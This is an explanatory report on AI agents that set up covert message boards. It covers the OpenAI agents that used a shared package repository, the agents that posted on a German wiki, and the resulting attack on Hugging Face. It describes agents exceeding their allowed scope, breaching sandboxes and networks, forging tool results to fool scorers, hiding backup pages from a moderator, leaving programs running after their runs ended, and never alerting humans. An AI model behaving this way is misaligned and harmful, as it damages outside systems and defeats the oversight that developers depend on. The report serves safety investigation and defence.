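A scheming model may only need other instances to follow its notes, even if they don't share its aims. In the experiments by Das and colleagues, the second instance had no misaligned aim and still acted on the note, apparently because it treated saved memory as trustworthy. This answers the objection to the persistence argument but only partly defends the selection argument. An instance that follows a note once, without adopting the writer's values, has no reason of its own to write another, so the notes may stop there. Instances can also refuse to follow a note. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, some agents refused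 the message and persuaded the sender to delete it.

#### Humans can read plain messages

Agents mostly write in ordinary language, and many also reason in it, so overseers can check both their messages and their reasoning. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, had argued that this would defeat any conspiracy, especially since a single instance could report the others. He withdrew the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast because, by his count, OpenAI's agents had gone undetected for three months.

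Readable messages help only if somebody reads them. Axios reports that the investigators had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, including one that had taken part in the hack. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents best placed to report the scheme were therefore the least likely to object to it. Readable memory is still worth having, and Redwood Research recommends it because it makes auditing easier. Redwood also warns that it may put a developer at a competitive disadvantage and that models may find it easy to hide meaning in ordinary text.

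#### Identical instances might act alike without communicating

Copies of one model in similar situations will often make the same choice. A thousand instances could all misbehave on the same day without communicating, and Anderson warns that something in a shared environment, such as a common codebase, could trigger this. Matching behaviour is therefore poor evidence of communication, and closing shared stores would not prevent this kind of misbehaviour. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, so that the monitor is less likely to fail in the same way.

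But however similar two copies are, one does not know what only the other has discovered. In the sales summary example, a second instance might well search the archive folder for regions.csv, but it would not know the file was there until it looked. Identical copies would also struggle to divide up work without some signal, since each would tend to choose the same part. A model could therefore still benefit from messages, and copies may find them easier to use because they are likely to understand a note as its writer meant it.

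#### A model may work for its score and care nothing for the future

Training rewards high scores, and a model that wants only a high score on its current task gains nothing from leaving a note that other instances will read after it submits its answer. The first premise of the persistence argument may well be false for many models for this reason.

Such a model could still have reason to write to agents running at the same time, since they may send back something useful before its run ends. Training can also make agents more helpful to one another than their own scores would justify. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training its agents as assistants to a lead agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. In July 2026, some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the rest, although many of them believed they had already lost any chance of a good score.

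An agent may also leave notes out of habit. Notes help agents complete long tasks, so a model may learn to write them wherever it is working. If other runs can read those notes, they may learn how the agent got around an obstacle, even if it never meant to tell them. Giving each run its own store would prevent this, but correcting the model's long-term aims would not.

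## The message boards in OpenAI's package repository

Between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI turned a package repository into a series of message boards, although OpenAI had given each run its own sandbox. Most public knowledge of the boards comes from two reports dated 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole episode. An independent report by Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, examines how the agents behaved during the busiest week.

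### One repository behind many sandboxes

OpenAI trained and tested its agents in sandboxes called containers, where they often needed software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package repository from JFrog, so that containers would not each contact public registries directly. It expected the repository, which cached downloaded packages, to limit contact with the internet and make installation more reliable.

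The arrangement also gave the runs a shared store. Until early July, many of them used the same login, which OpenAI had supplied. An agent with only the permissions needed to install packages could also create cache entries and list those that other agents had created. As Wijk and colleagues understood it, JFrog had not explicitly designed Artifactory to keep users' activity separate.

Every run could read and modify the cache's list of entries, so a shared resource matrix would have marked it with both an R and an M for every run. The agents could write to one another without a stolen password or a software flaw. Stronger containers would not have restored the separation between runs, because it failed at the repository.

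### From a stray file to a request for help

OpenAI's table of events begins on 20 April with the first known case of an agent writing a file to Artifactory. The fuller account in the same report starts on 8 May, with a training task in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet. The task referred to documents on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the documents and failed. The attempt left a file in the repository, but the file contained no message.

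The first known message followed on 12 May. An agent in another training run needed a protein database file that its task had left out. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it wrote a note to Artifactory that named the file and asked anyone who found it to upload it.

The next day, other agents exploring Artifactory began to find notes like this one and add their own. The first note may never have helped its writer. OpenAI reports no reply that supplied the file, and another agent that needed the same file on 13 May searched the web for it. A message board could still form because the note had survived and other agents could find it.

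By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to help them get internet access. By 17 June, they were also exchanging messages on a second copy of Artifactory. Training of a new, "highly persistent" experimental model began on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. That model had access to Artifactory during training, and so to messages earlier models had left there.

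On 26 June, an agent found a message board in Artifactory and noted in its reasoning that agents with different tasks were using it to help one another. Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory the same day. On 4 July, their traffic overloaded the repository and caused an outage. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh installation on 6 July, and says this erased all the messages. It resumed its tests the next day.

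### New boards on 8 July

The tests that resumed used ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can break into software. Each agent must attack a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. Their computing budgets varied widely, and some were large enough for several days of work.

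Agents had a new board within about a day, using a route that the rebuild had left open. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory by about 17:00 UTC on 8 July. At about 23:00, an agent that did not know about this board started another elsewhere in the repository, which became the main board. OpenAI's table lists the first write to a board at 16:01. That time may include test entries, which the main board's founder had been creating for about seven hours before it posted a message.

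The founder called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible because the target program discarded the output affected by the specified weakness. It had also noticed that many other agents were using the same Artifactory, and that it could create directories in the cache whose names they could all read. It wrote its first message as a directory name, asking for ideas about the task.

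Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, the totals were 76 agents and 1,953 messages. Many more agents joined when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. Each batch brought new readers to the existing messages, so much of the growth resulted from OpenAI's launch schedule. Traffic peaked on 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

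Wijk and colleagues sorted the entries by their wording. The sorting was approximate and missed some messages and files, but it gives an idea of what agents used the board for.

| Content | Number, 7–13 July |
|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as plans and requests to wait | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

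On 10 July, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face on the internet and posted them to the board. About 700 agents then attacked the company's systems, mostly hoping to learn how ExploitGym would score them. The board let hundreds of them switch to the attack within hours of one agent reporting a way in.

### The five steps on the main board

Messages on the main board completed all five steps, from writing to action, on a large scale.

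Agents needed almost no privilege to write, and the limit on the length of a directory name did little to restrict how much they wrote, because they could create so many entries. The file fragments that Wijk and colleagues print each hold about 180 characters of data, or roughly 1,000 bits, so agents split each file over 179 entries on average. Between 7 and 13 July they created about 973,000 of these fragments. That averages more than 2,000 bits per second from the founder's first message to the end of 13 July, over twenty times the rate that the Orange Book classed as high.

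The messages survived because Artifactory stored them outside the containers. Containers sometimes reset, which returned the agent inside to an earlier state and wiped its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that read its own messages without remembering that it had sent them. Some agents began to save copies of their notes on the board as a precaution. Others tried to edit or delete messages. The investigators saw no such attempt succeed but could not rule out that some had.

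The agents found the board without being told about it, because the cache showed them one another's activity. Agents that were stuck, usually on impossible tasks, searched Artifactory for a way to cheat and saw packages that other agents had requested. Once the board was running, its messages began with the same two letters, which put them at the top of the listing that agents normally saw. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one agent wrote in its reasoning. About 1,200 agents took part, a small minority of those OpenAI had launched.

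Many messages were so terse that Wijk and colleagues expected other agents to struggle with them. The founder's first message, for example, gave little more than the name of its task, the words "no consumer" and a request for ideas. Yet other agents often understood such messages immediately. The investigators suggest that the agents shared unstated context because they were instances of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran OpenAI's experimental model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, so messages could also pass between different models.

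The investigators found evidence that agents acted on messages by matching the board with transcripts of individual runs. They could often identify which agent wrote a message, which agent read it and what the reader did next. In one case, an agent was working on a different project when it read that another agent had found a way into Hugging Face. It reasoned that the Hugging Face access was more important, switched projects and posted an alert to the others.

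### How work outlasted single runs

#### The founder's successor

About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent announced that it had the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could "take over research" and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects in several messages. The newcomer skipped at least one piece of work because the file showed the founder had already done it.

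This successor became one of the board's main coordinators. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and agents that accepted them often gave parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 30 runs and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor.

The founder kept running for hours after it handed over its notes, so this was coordination between two running agents. The handover meant that the project no longer depended on the founder's run, which had little budget left.

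Some agents went further and left behind programs that sent information to the board after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped.

#### Mailboxes and shared duties

By the evening of 9 July, the board's main list had grown to an unwieldy 14 megabytes, and one agent created a separate directory as a mailbox. Nobody ever posted in it. About five hours later, another agent created its own mailbox, apparently without having seen the first. It told others how to use it, then tried to reply to another agent the same way but found that agent had no mailbox.

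The idea spread slowly after that. Several hours later, a third agent looked into another agent's mailbox and reasoned that it would adopt "this new convention". Its own mailbox eventually held 124 entries. Wijk and colleagues counted 19,504 messages that had used mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that copying began only after the second agent had made its mailbox. Someone who saw only the board's contents might have concluded that the second agent copied the first, because the mailboxes appeared one after another.

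Agents also developed rules for managing shared work. A file could have an owner, and other agents could ask everyone to hold off or could veto a plan. These rules helped one team continue when a member was absent. A shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another member had a backup but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to write there. It looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

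#### Signed messages

Any agent could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted action. Within an hour, agents began to use digital signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the holder of the same secret key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys for checking their signatures and sent 429 signed messages.

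The signatures could show that a name still belonged to the agent that had first claimed it, but not that the first claim was honest. They also worked only if readers checked them. At least one agent considered checking a signature but decided that the message looked genuine and acted on it.

#### Later agents and a different model

The board stayed in use after most of the agents that built it had stopped. A large share of them stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. All eleven agents that the investigators' analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack were gone from the board by then or shortly afterwards. The investigators do not know why so many runs ended together, but suspect that an outside process killed them. Traffic fell sharply, but the remaining agents kept using the board and introduced signatures the next day.

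After 13 July, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and sent many more signed messages. Wijk and colleagues say the newcomers picked up the practice from the earlier agents, but they did not trace individual cases because the activity fell outside the dates they had agreed to study. Their explanation is plausible, but agents can also arrive at the same idea separately, as they did with the mailboxes.

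A stronger case occurred on 19 July. According to OpenAI, agents running a different unreleased model in a separate test found keys and code that earlier agents had left in parts of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. They used the keys and code to regain administrator access to Artifactory.

This case is convincing even without a comparison run, because the records included a stolen key that the new agents could not have worked out themselves. The new agents might have found another way in, but the one they used depended on what the earlier agents had left.

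OpenAI does not indicate that the earlier agents intended the material for the agents that later read it, but it was still useful to the later agents. A defender who searched the cache only for text that looked like a message could have missed this material.

### Where coordination failed

The agents had coordinators and passed assignments down, but even the founder's successor accounted for only about a tenth of assignments, and many agents worked on whatever they thought useful. Their rules also often broke down. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes the agents as having organised themselves into "a sprawling hierarchy", which overstates how hierarchical they were.

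One agent proposed a risky step and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. When nobody answered in time, it treated the silence as consent. Another agent had asked everyone to leave a shared repository alone, then found that somebody had changed it anyway. It could not tell whether the other agent had been careless or malicious. Of the 5,855 files that Wijk and colleagues identified in the full copy of the board, 1,366 were incomplete or corrupted.

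The board spread mistakes as well as discoveries. Containers tended to reset in waves, and agents tried to predict the next one. One agent declared on very little evidence that the waves came at regular intervals, and others soon proved it wrong. Another agent later made a similar prediction and persuaded several others to hurry their plans, but the wave did not arrive at the predicted time.

A mistake about the scorer wasted far more of the agents' time. Within hours of the main board's creation, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could have submitted correct answers without solving their tasks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Agents even warned newcomers not to look at the ready-made answers, in case this disqualified them. OpenAI was not running any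 such check, yet hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past it, and none of them corrected the error for the others.

Wijk and colleagues think that, by working together, the agents reached several technical milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. One agent alone could not have learned from some of the experiments, because they ended the run of whichever agent tried them and only the others could see the result. When one agent volunteered for such a test and did not return, others warned everyone within minutes not to repeat it.

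By 13 July, the agents still had not found a general method of fooling the scorer, which was the aim of most of their joint projects. Wijk and colleagues could not determine how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction. The poor coordination offers defenders only limited reassurance, because it did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

### How METR and Redwood Research investigated

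Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, and they used about $400,000 worth. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions in some depth.

Their two main sources were a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had made the copy on 20 July, and it contained about 1.2 million entries. The transcripts recorded what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote along the way.

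The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They tried to match random messages from the board to the agents that had written them, but most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

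The investigators then repeated their test with 100 random messages. They traced 93 messages to the exact actions that had produced them, and another six to the agents responsible. They concluded that their data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board in the week from 7 July. Agents also communicated in other parts of Artifactory and on outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory.

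Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. These agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. Wijk and colleagues warn that their report may therefore make the coordination look more impressive than it was.

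Because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, it might also have protected other agents. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have.

The number of agents on the board can be checked against a plain text search of the transcripts, but the estimate that 700 of them joined the attack depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of what each agent was doing. Accounts of why an agent made a particular decision depend on that judgement even more, except where the investigators checked the original text themselves.

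OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether similar incidents had happened before, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

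The outside evidence is therefore strongest for the main board's first five days, which cover its founding, growth and handover to its successor. For the earlier boards, the investigators saw only one transcript, from 26 June. The evidence for the request for help on 12 May and the reuse of old material on 19 July comes from OpenAI's account. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it was published and were not tasked with checking it.

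It is also unclear whether other shared stores have had a similar history. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The figure of more than 80 covers loss of control in general, so we can't tell from it how often agents have built message boards.

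## What task and training records show about the agents' motives

Records of the agents' tasks and training offer some evidence of why they began writing to one another. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched millions of past training and test runs for similar behaviour, examining both the models' written reasoning and their actions. The outside investigators could not check the part of this work that covered training because it was outside their agreed scope.

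### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them in its internal tests, despite many attempts. Those 198 tasks are 22% of the benchmark, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Of every 100 tasks discussed, then, 93 came from the 198 unsolved tasks and 7 from the other 700. Dividing one rate by the other gives

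(93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 0.47 ÷ 0.01 = 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

An unsolved task may be hard, or it may be impossible, meaning that nobody could take over the target program through the one weakness that the task specifies. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that their benchmark might include impossible tasks, because they drew the weaknesses from real software and did not have a proven solution for every one. Some weaknesses may only crash the program. The benchmark's creators later estimated, in an email to the writer of the blog post *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, that 60–70% of the tasks were solvable with the usual security protections switched off. That would make roughly 270 to 360 of the 898 tasks impossible, and probably more with the protections on.

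Every impossible task should also be unsolved, yet the lowest estimate of impossible tasks exceeds OpenAI's count of unsolved ones by about 70. The estimate may be too high, or the two figures may use different definitions of success. Wang and colleagues count a success only if a second AI model confirms that the agent used the specified weakness. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 flags but used the specified weakness for only 120 of them. OpenAI ran no such check in July. If it also counted flags alone in its records of earlier attempts, those records would list some impossible tasks as solved.

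The 47-fold difference may also partly reflect time. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while an agent with an impossible task can spend the rest of its budget looking around. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when it let them reason for longer, and some had far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. Longer runs would have this effect even if the agents' motives stayed the same. For example, if an agent has a 1% chance of finding the board in any given hour, its chance of finding it is about 2% after two hours and 52% after three days.

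Some models give up on an impossible task instead of cheating. When Wang and colleagues tested other companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged the weakness unusable. A few agents that reached the same conclusion looked for a different weakness, although the instructions required them to use the given one. OpenAI had trained its experimental model to be highly persistent, and its agents rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task.

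Developers could therefore give agents credit for correctly reporting impossible tasks, or remove those tasks. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty training tasks, but that unstable systems and small configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every task is solvable at the scale it trains.

### How training could teach agents to leave notes

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and training adjusts its weights to make what it did in high-scoring runs more likely, regardless of how it got the score.

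OpenAI's explanation of the message boards starts with the official collaboration tool it provides. It trains its leading models to divide a job among a few sub-agents, which use the tool to exchange information. During this training, the models benefit from working with other agents.

In rare cases, agents also collaborated when the official tool was switched off. First, an agent would write a note to a shared service, often as external memory or just to test the service. Another agent would find the note and infer that other agents were present and could be reached the same way. OpenAI gives an invented example of the next stage, in which an agent offers its answer to one test question and asks for the answer to another. Training then reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI believes that the habit carried over from the official tool, and that it probably made agents more likely to think of using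 Artifactory as a message board when the July tests began.

If this account is right, an agent can start the process without intending to send a message. It might save a note in a shared store for its own use, or leave a stray file there, as an agent did in Artifactory on 8 May.

Training also rewarded other unintended behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It used a weakness in the setup to get the original and copied it. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, on a website that offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator access and changed the time. Both agents received a reward. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the July incident. Out-of-bounds probing of computer systems increased during at least one of them.

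In the training run that OpenAI examined for unauthorised communication, the overall rate stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as agents passing on data they had no permission to share, rose sharply. Suppose that 20 in every 10,000 runs involve unauthorised messages throughout training, while the number of serious cases among them grows from 1 to 10. A developer who tracked only the total would miss this increase, so developers need to grade incidents by severity as well as count them.

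The flat rate doesn't quite fit OpenAI's explanation. If rewards had strengthened the habit of writing to other agents, the total would probably have risen. Perhaps agents could communicate only in the few environments where they found a shared service, which would have capped the total. Or training may have changed what agents did with a channel more than how often they used one. Training a similar model without the collaboration tool would directly test whether its agents still learned to leave notes for one another.

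### What remains after a wipe

Unlike ordinary use, training changes a model's weights. If an agent finds a message board during training, uses it and scores well, training makes similar behaviour slightly more likely in later versions of the model, and deleting the messages does not reverse that change.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI between the wipe of 6 July and the new board of 8 July. According to OpenAI, the agents that built the new board ran on the experimental model, which the company had trained while the old board was in use. They could not read the old messages, but they may have kept habits that those messages had helped to form.

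The agents probably did not remember the earlier board itself. The new one used a different part of Artifactory, and the founder of the main board took about seven hours to get from its first test entry to its first message. Wijk and colleagues quote its reasoning at the time: "Could communicate via cache names!" The wording suggests that the agent had just discovered the idea. The quotation is not conclusive, because a model can act on a learned habit without mentioning it, but it fits a general habit of searching shared services when stuck better than knowledge of a particular location. Researchers could test this by giving the same tasks and an empty repository to the experimental model and to a version from before the first board existed, then comparing how often each looked for other agents.

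Model weights are hard to use for sending a deliberate message because an agent has little control over what training retains. Wiping the shared store is still worthwhile, since it removes exact details, such as stolen keys, that a general habit learned in training could not replace. But if the channel was open during training, a defender has to consider the models as well as the store. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the experimental model and the models derived from it.

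A model can also pass on habits by generating training data for other models. Wijk and colleagues were not asked to find out whether the experimental model would have influenced OpenAI's products in this way. OpenAI now plans to filter such data more strictly and test the models it uses as teachers.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in the hour when the most agents joined. One agent could have several motives.

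| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents joined the attack mainly to understand the scorer, though the investigators did not have time to check the classifications of motives in detail. The agents' reasons for first writing on the board may have been different.

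OpenAI was not checking how agents obtained their flags, but the agents had read a paper by Wang and colleagues that describes a judge that does check this, which makes their interest in the scorer less strange. When human experts reviewed 58 successful attempts, the judge, running GPT-5.5, agreed with them on all 58.

Helping other agents mattered more than its last place in the table suggests. Agents usually shared discoveries freely, even when sharing did nothing for their own tasks. Explicit trades were rare, and the investigators did not notice agents taking from the group while working only for themselves. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment that would benefit the others. The others urged it to go ahead, and it agreed, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another agent in a similar position reasoned, "We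 should obey collective."

Some agents left programs that kept reporting to the board after the agents themselves had stopped, which could not improve those agents' own scores. A wish to be useful to their peers could explain this without any long-term plan, and their training in teamwork may have given them that wish. The same wish could lead an agent to write to a later instance.

### Whom they tried to deceive

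At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that gave a reason wanted to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents were trying to thwart human reviewers. The agents discussed their deceptions openly in their reasoning and seemed uninterested in disguising that reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it.

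OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The forgeries they noticed were small and obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to spot.

A few agents misled people or considered doing so. The clearest cases involved outsiders. For instance, when agents made malicious changes at Hugging Face, they sometimes attached harmless-sounding descriptions. One agent considered keeping a method off the board, partly to avoid a "service patch", which may have meant a fix by human engineers.

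No agent alerted a human to what was going on. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea on the grounds that it amounted to manipulating a person, and the first agent dropped it.

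Few agents showed such restraint. The instructions limited agents to the specified weakness, and many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was not allowed. One noted this but carried on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Reward hacking or scheming

The evidence of scheming would be strong if an agent covered its tracks because it expected OpenAI's staff to stop it, kept concealing its actions when doing so could no longer affect any score, or left notes urging later models to keep an aim secret from the company.

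The transcripts contain little of this. The agents mostly tried to get a passing score, wrote their plans openly and aimed their deception at the system they expected to mark them. This is reward hacking, although on an unusually large and organised scale.

Some of the agents' behavior is closer to scheming. They knew they were breaking the rules, worked hard on methods of deception and gave the board an authority that belonged to their human overseers. One could also argue that a scorer acts on the developer's behalf, so agents that fooled it were hiding from the developer and therefore scheming. The narrower reading seems more useful, because an agent that deceives a scorer to pass a test may behave quite differently from one that deceives people to avoid being shut down. However, the evidence for the narrower reading comes largely from searches of written reasoning, which could miss an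 agent that never wrote down its real aim.

### Production prompts and later models

The July agents ran with short, generic instructions and without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attempting ExploitGym breaks into computer systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with a production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model) could cut this rate by more than 99%. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

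The test also measured break-ins, but agents could write on the message boards using access that OpenAI had given them, so a prompt that prevents break-ins may not prevent agents from leaving messages. Even if the prompt reduced the number of agents communicating by the same factor of 100, 12 of the 1,200 on the main board would remain, and two are enough to start a board and reply on it.

In a post about its preparations for releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that, based on retrospective testing, its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. Tests on recorded runs can show which actions a safeguard would have caught, but not what a persistent agent would have tried next.

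GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a new test modelled on the incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

A model that never misbehaves in testing may still do so occasionally in use. If a model misbehaved in 1% of cases, it would have about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent trials without a failure, yet tens of thousands of agents would produce hundreds of failures. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It said readers should also consider the failures that remain and the signs that the model can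 tell when it is being tested. The same update clarified how one of the tests, a honeypot that tempts the model to misbehave, relates to the model's training and to the incident. The connection to training matters because a model that has trained on similar situations may behave well in those and badly elsewhere.

The 48% and 0% figures also concern attacks beyond the authorised target, not messages between agents. An agent that attacked only its authorised target could still post a request for help where the next run would find it.

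## Agents that left messages on public websites

Agents can use any website that lets strangers post as a shared store, even if it doesn't belong to the company that runs them. One run can leave a note there for another, and the website's owner may not know what the note is for. In mid-2026, agents left messages for one another on an old German wiki and on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code.

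### The German wiki

After the attack on Hugging Face, researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched the internet for signs of other agents acting without permission. Von Arx runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale. According to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of website such agents might be able to write to, and its suggestions included early wikis. They told Reuters that they found the messages in late August, and they published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki on 4 September.

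Most of the messages were on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers found about 18,000 posts in total, dating from 11 May to 2 July. The dataset they released is smaller, with 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages according to TechSpot, perhaps because it leaves out some sites or deleted pages.

Anyone could read and edit DseWiki, so the only barrier was OpenAI's restriction on its agents, which were supposed to read the web without writing to it. Willison thinks this restriction relied on the false assumption that a request to read a web page can never change the page.

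#### Sharing answers to timed questions

The agents had to look up facts on the web, such as US statistics. Each usually had to answer five questions in a row. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of 43 and a half minutes during which it could search the web but did not know the next question. After the break, it might have only 65 seconds to answer.

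The agents had so little time that they asked one another for answers and pooled their results. Larsen says they also sent "lookahead parties", presumably agents that reached later questions first and reported back (comment quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*).

The agents first managed to write to DseWiki on 24 May, when they posted lists of useful links. A moderator noticed on 2 June and removed the posts as spam. On 16 June, activity jumped and agents began to address one another directly. They made about 13,000 edits in the following week, on a site that had been getting two a year.

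This sequence resembles OpenAI's explanation of how its agents learned to communicate, in which one agent leaves a note and another finds it and replies. The early lists of links may have been notes that agents wrote for themselves, but the posts aren't enough to confirm this.

#### Backup copies

On 19 June, an agent noticed that a moderator was deleting pages. It warned the other agents and directed them to a backup page, which it had named so that the moderator would probably reach it last. The moderator was a volunteer dealing with what looked like spam, and had no access to the agents or their instructions.

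Deleting a page did not fully remove its text either. DseWiki keeps a history of all but the shortest edits, and the researchers used it to reconstruct most of the deleted pages. To remove such messages, a site owner also has to clear the history, but should first save a copy for investigators.

The agents stopped editing on 22 June, after making edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. They posted again only on 1 and 2 July, on a different topic.

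#### How the agents chose the same site

It is still unclear how so many agents ended up on one obscure wiki. Willison suggests that they may have learned its location in training. A website's name is short, so a model would retain it more easily than the contents of a message. New agents could then still meet on the wiki after a moderator had wiped it.

The agents could also have found DseWiki by searching. They tried at least one other wiki first, which suggests they didn't already know where to go. Copies of the same model looking for the same kind of site might also settle on the same few candidates. One test of Willison's idea would be to compare the first sites the model tried before its training in May with the first sites it tried afterward.

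### What the posts leave out

Von Arx and colleagues could see what the agents wrote and when, but not their reasoning, which only OpenAI has. They also could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing.

On 20 June, an agent described a way around one of OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another agent reported that it had worked. The second agent had very likely read the first one's post, but its claim of success might have been wrong, and it might already have been trying something similar. A transcript of its run could settle both questions. Investigators did have transcripts for OpenAI's package repository, where a second agent's mailbox looked like a copy of the first agent's, but the second agent's reasoning suggested that it wasn't.

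Agents that read the wiki without posting left no edits, so the posts cannot show how many agents used the shared answers or how much their scores improved. The posts also cannot show how many agents wrote there. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 different names, but an agent can use several names or share one with other agents.

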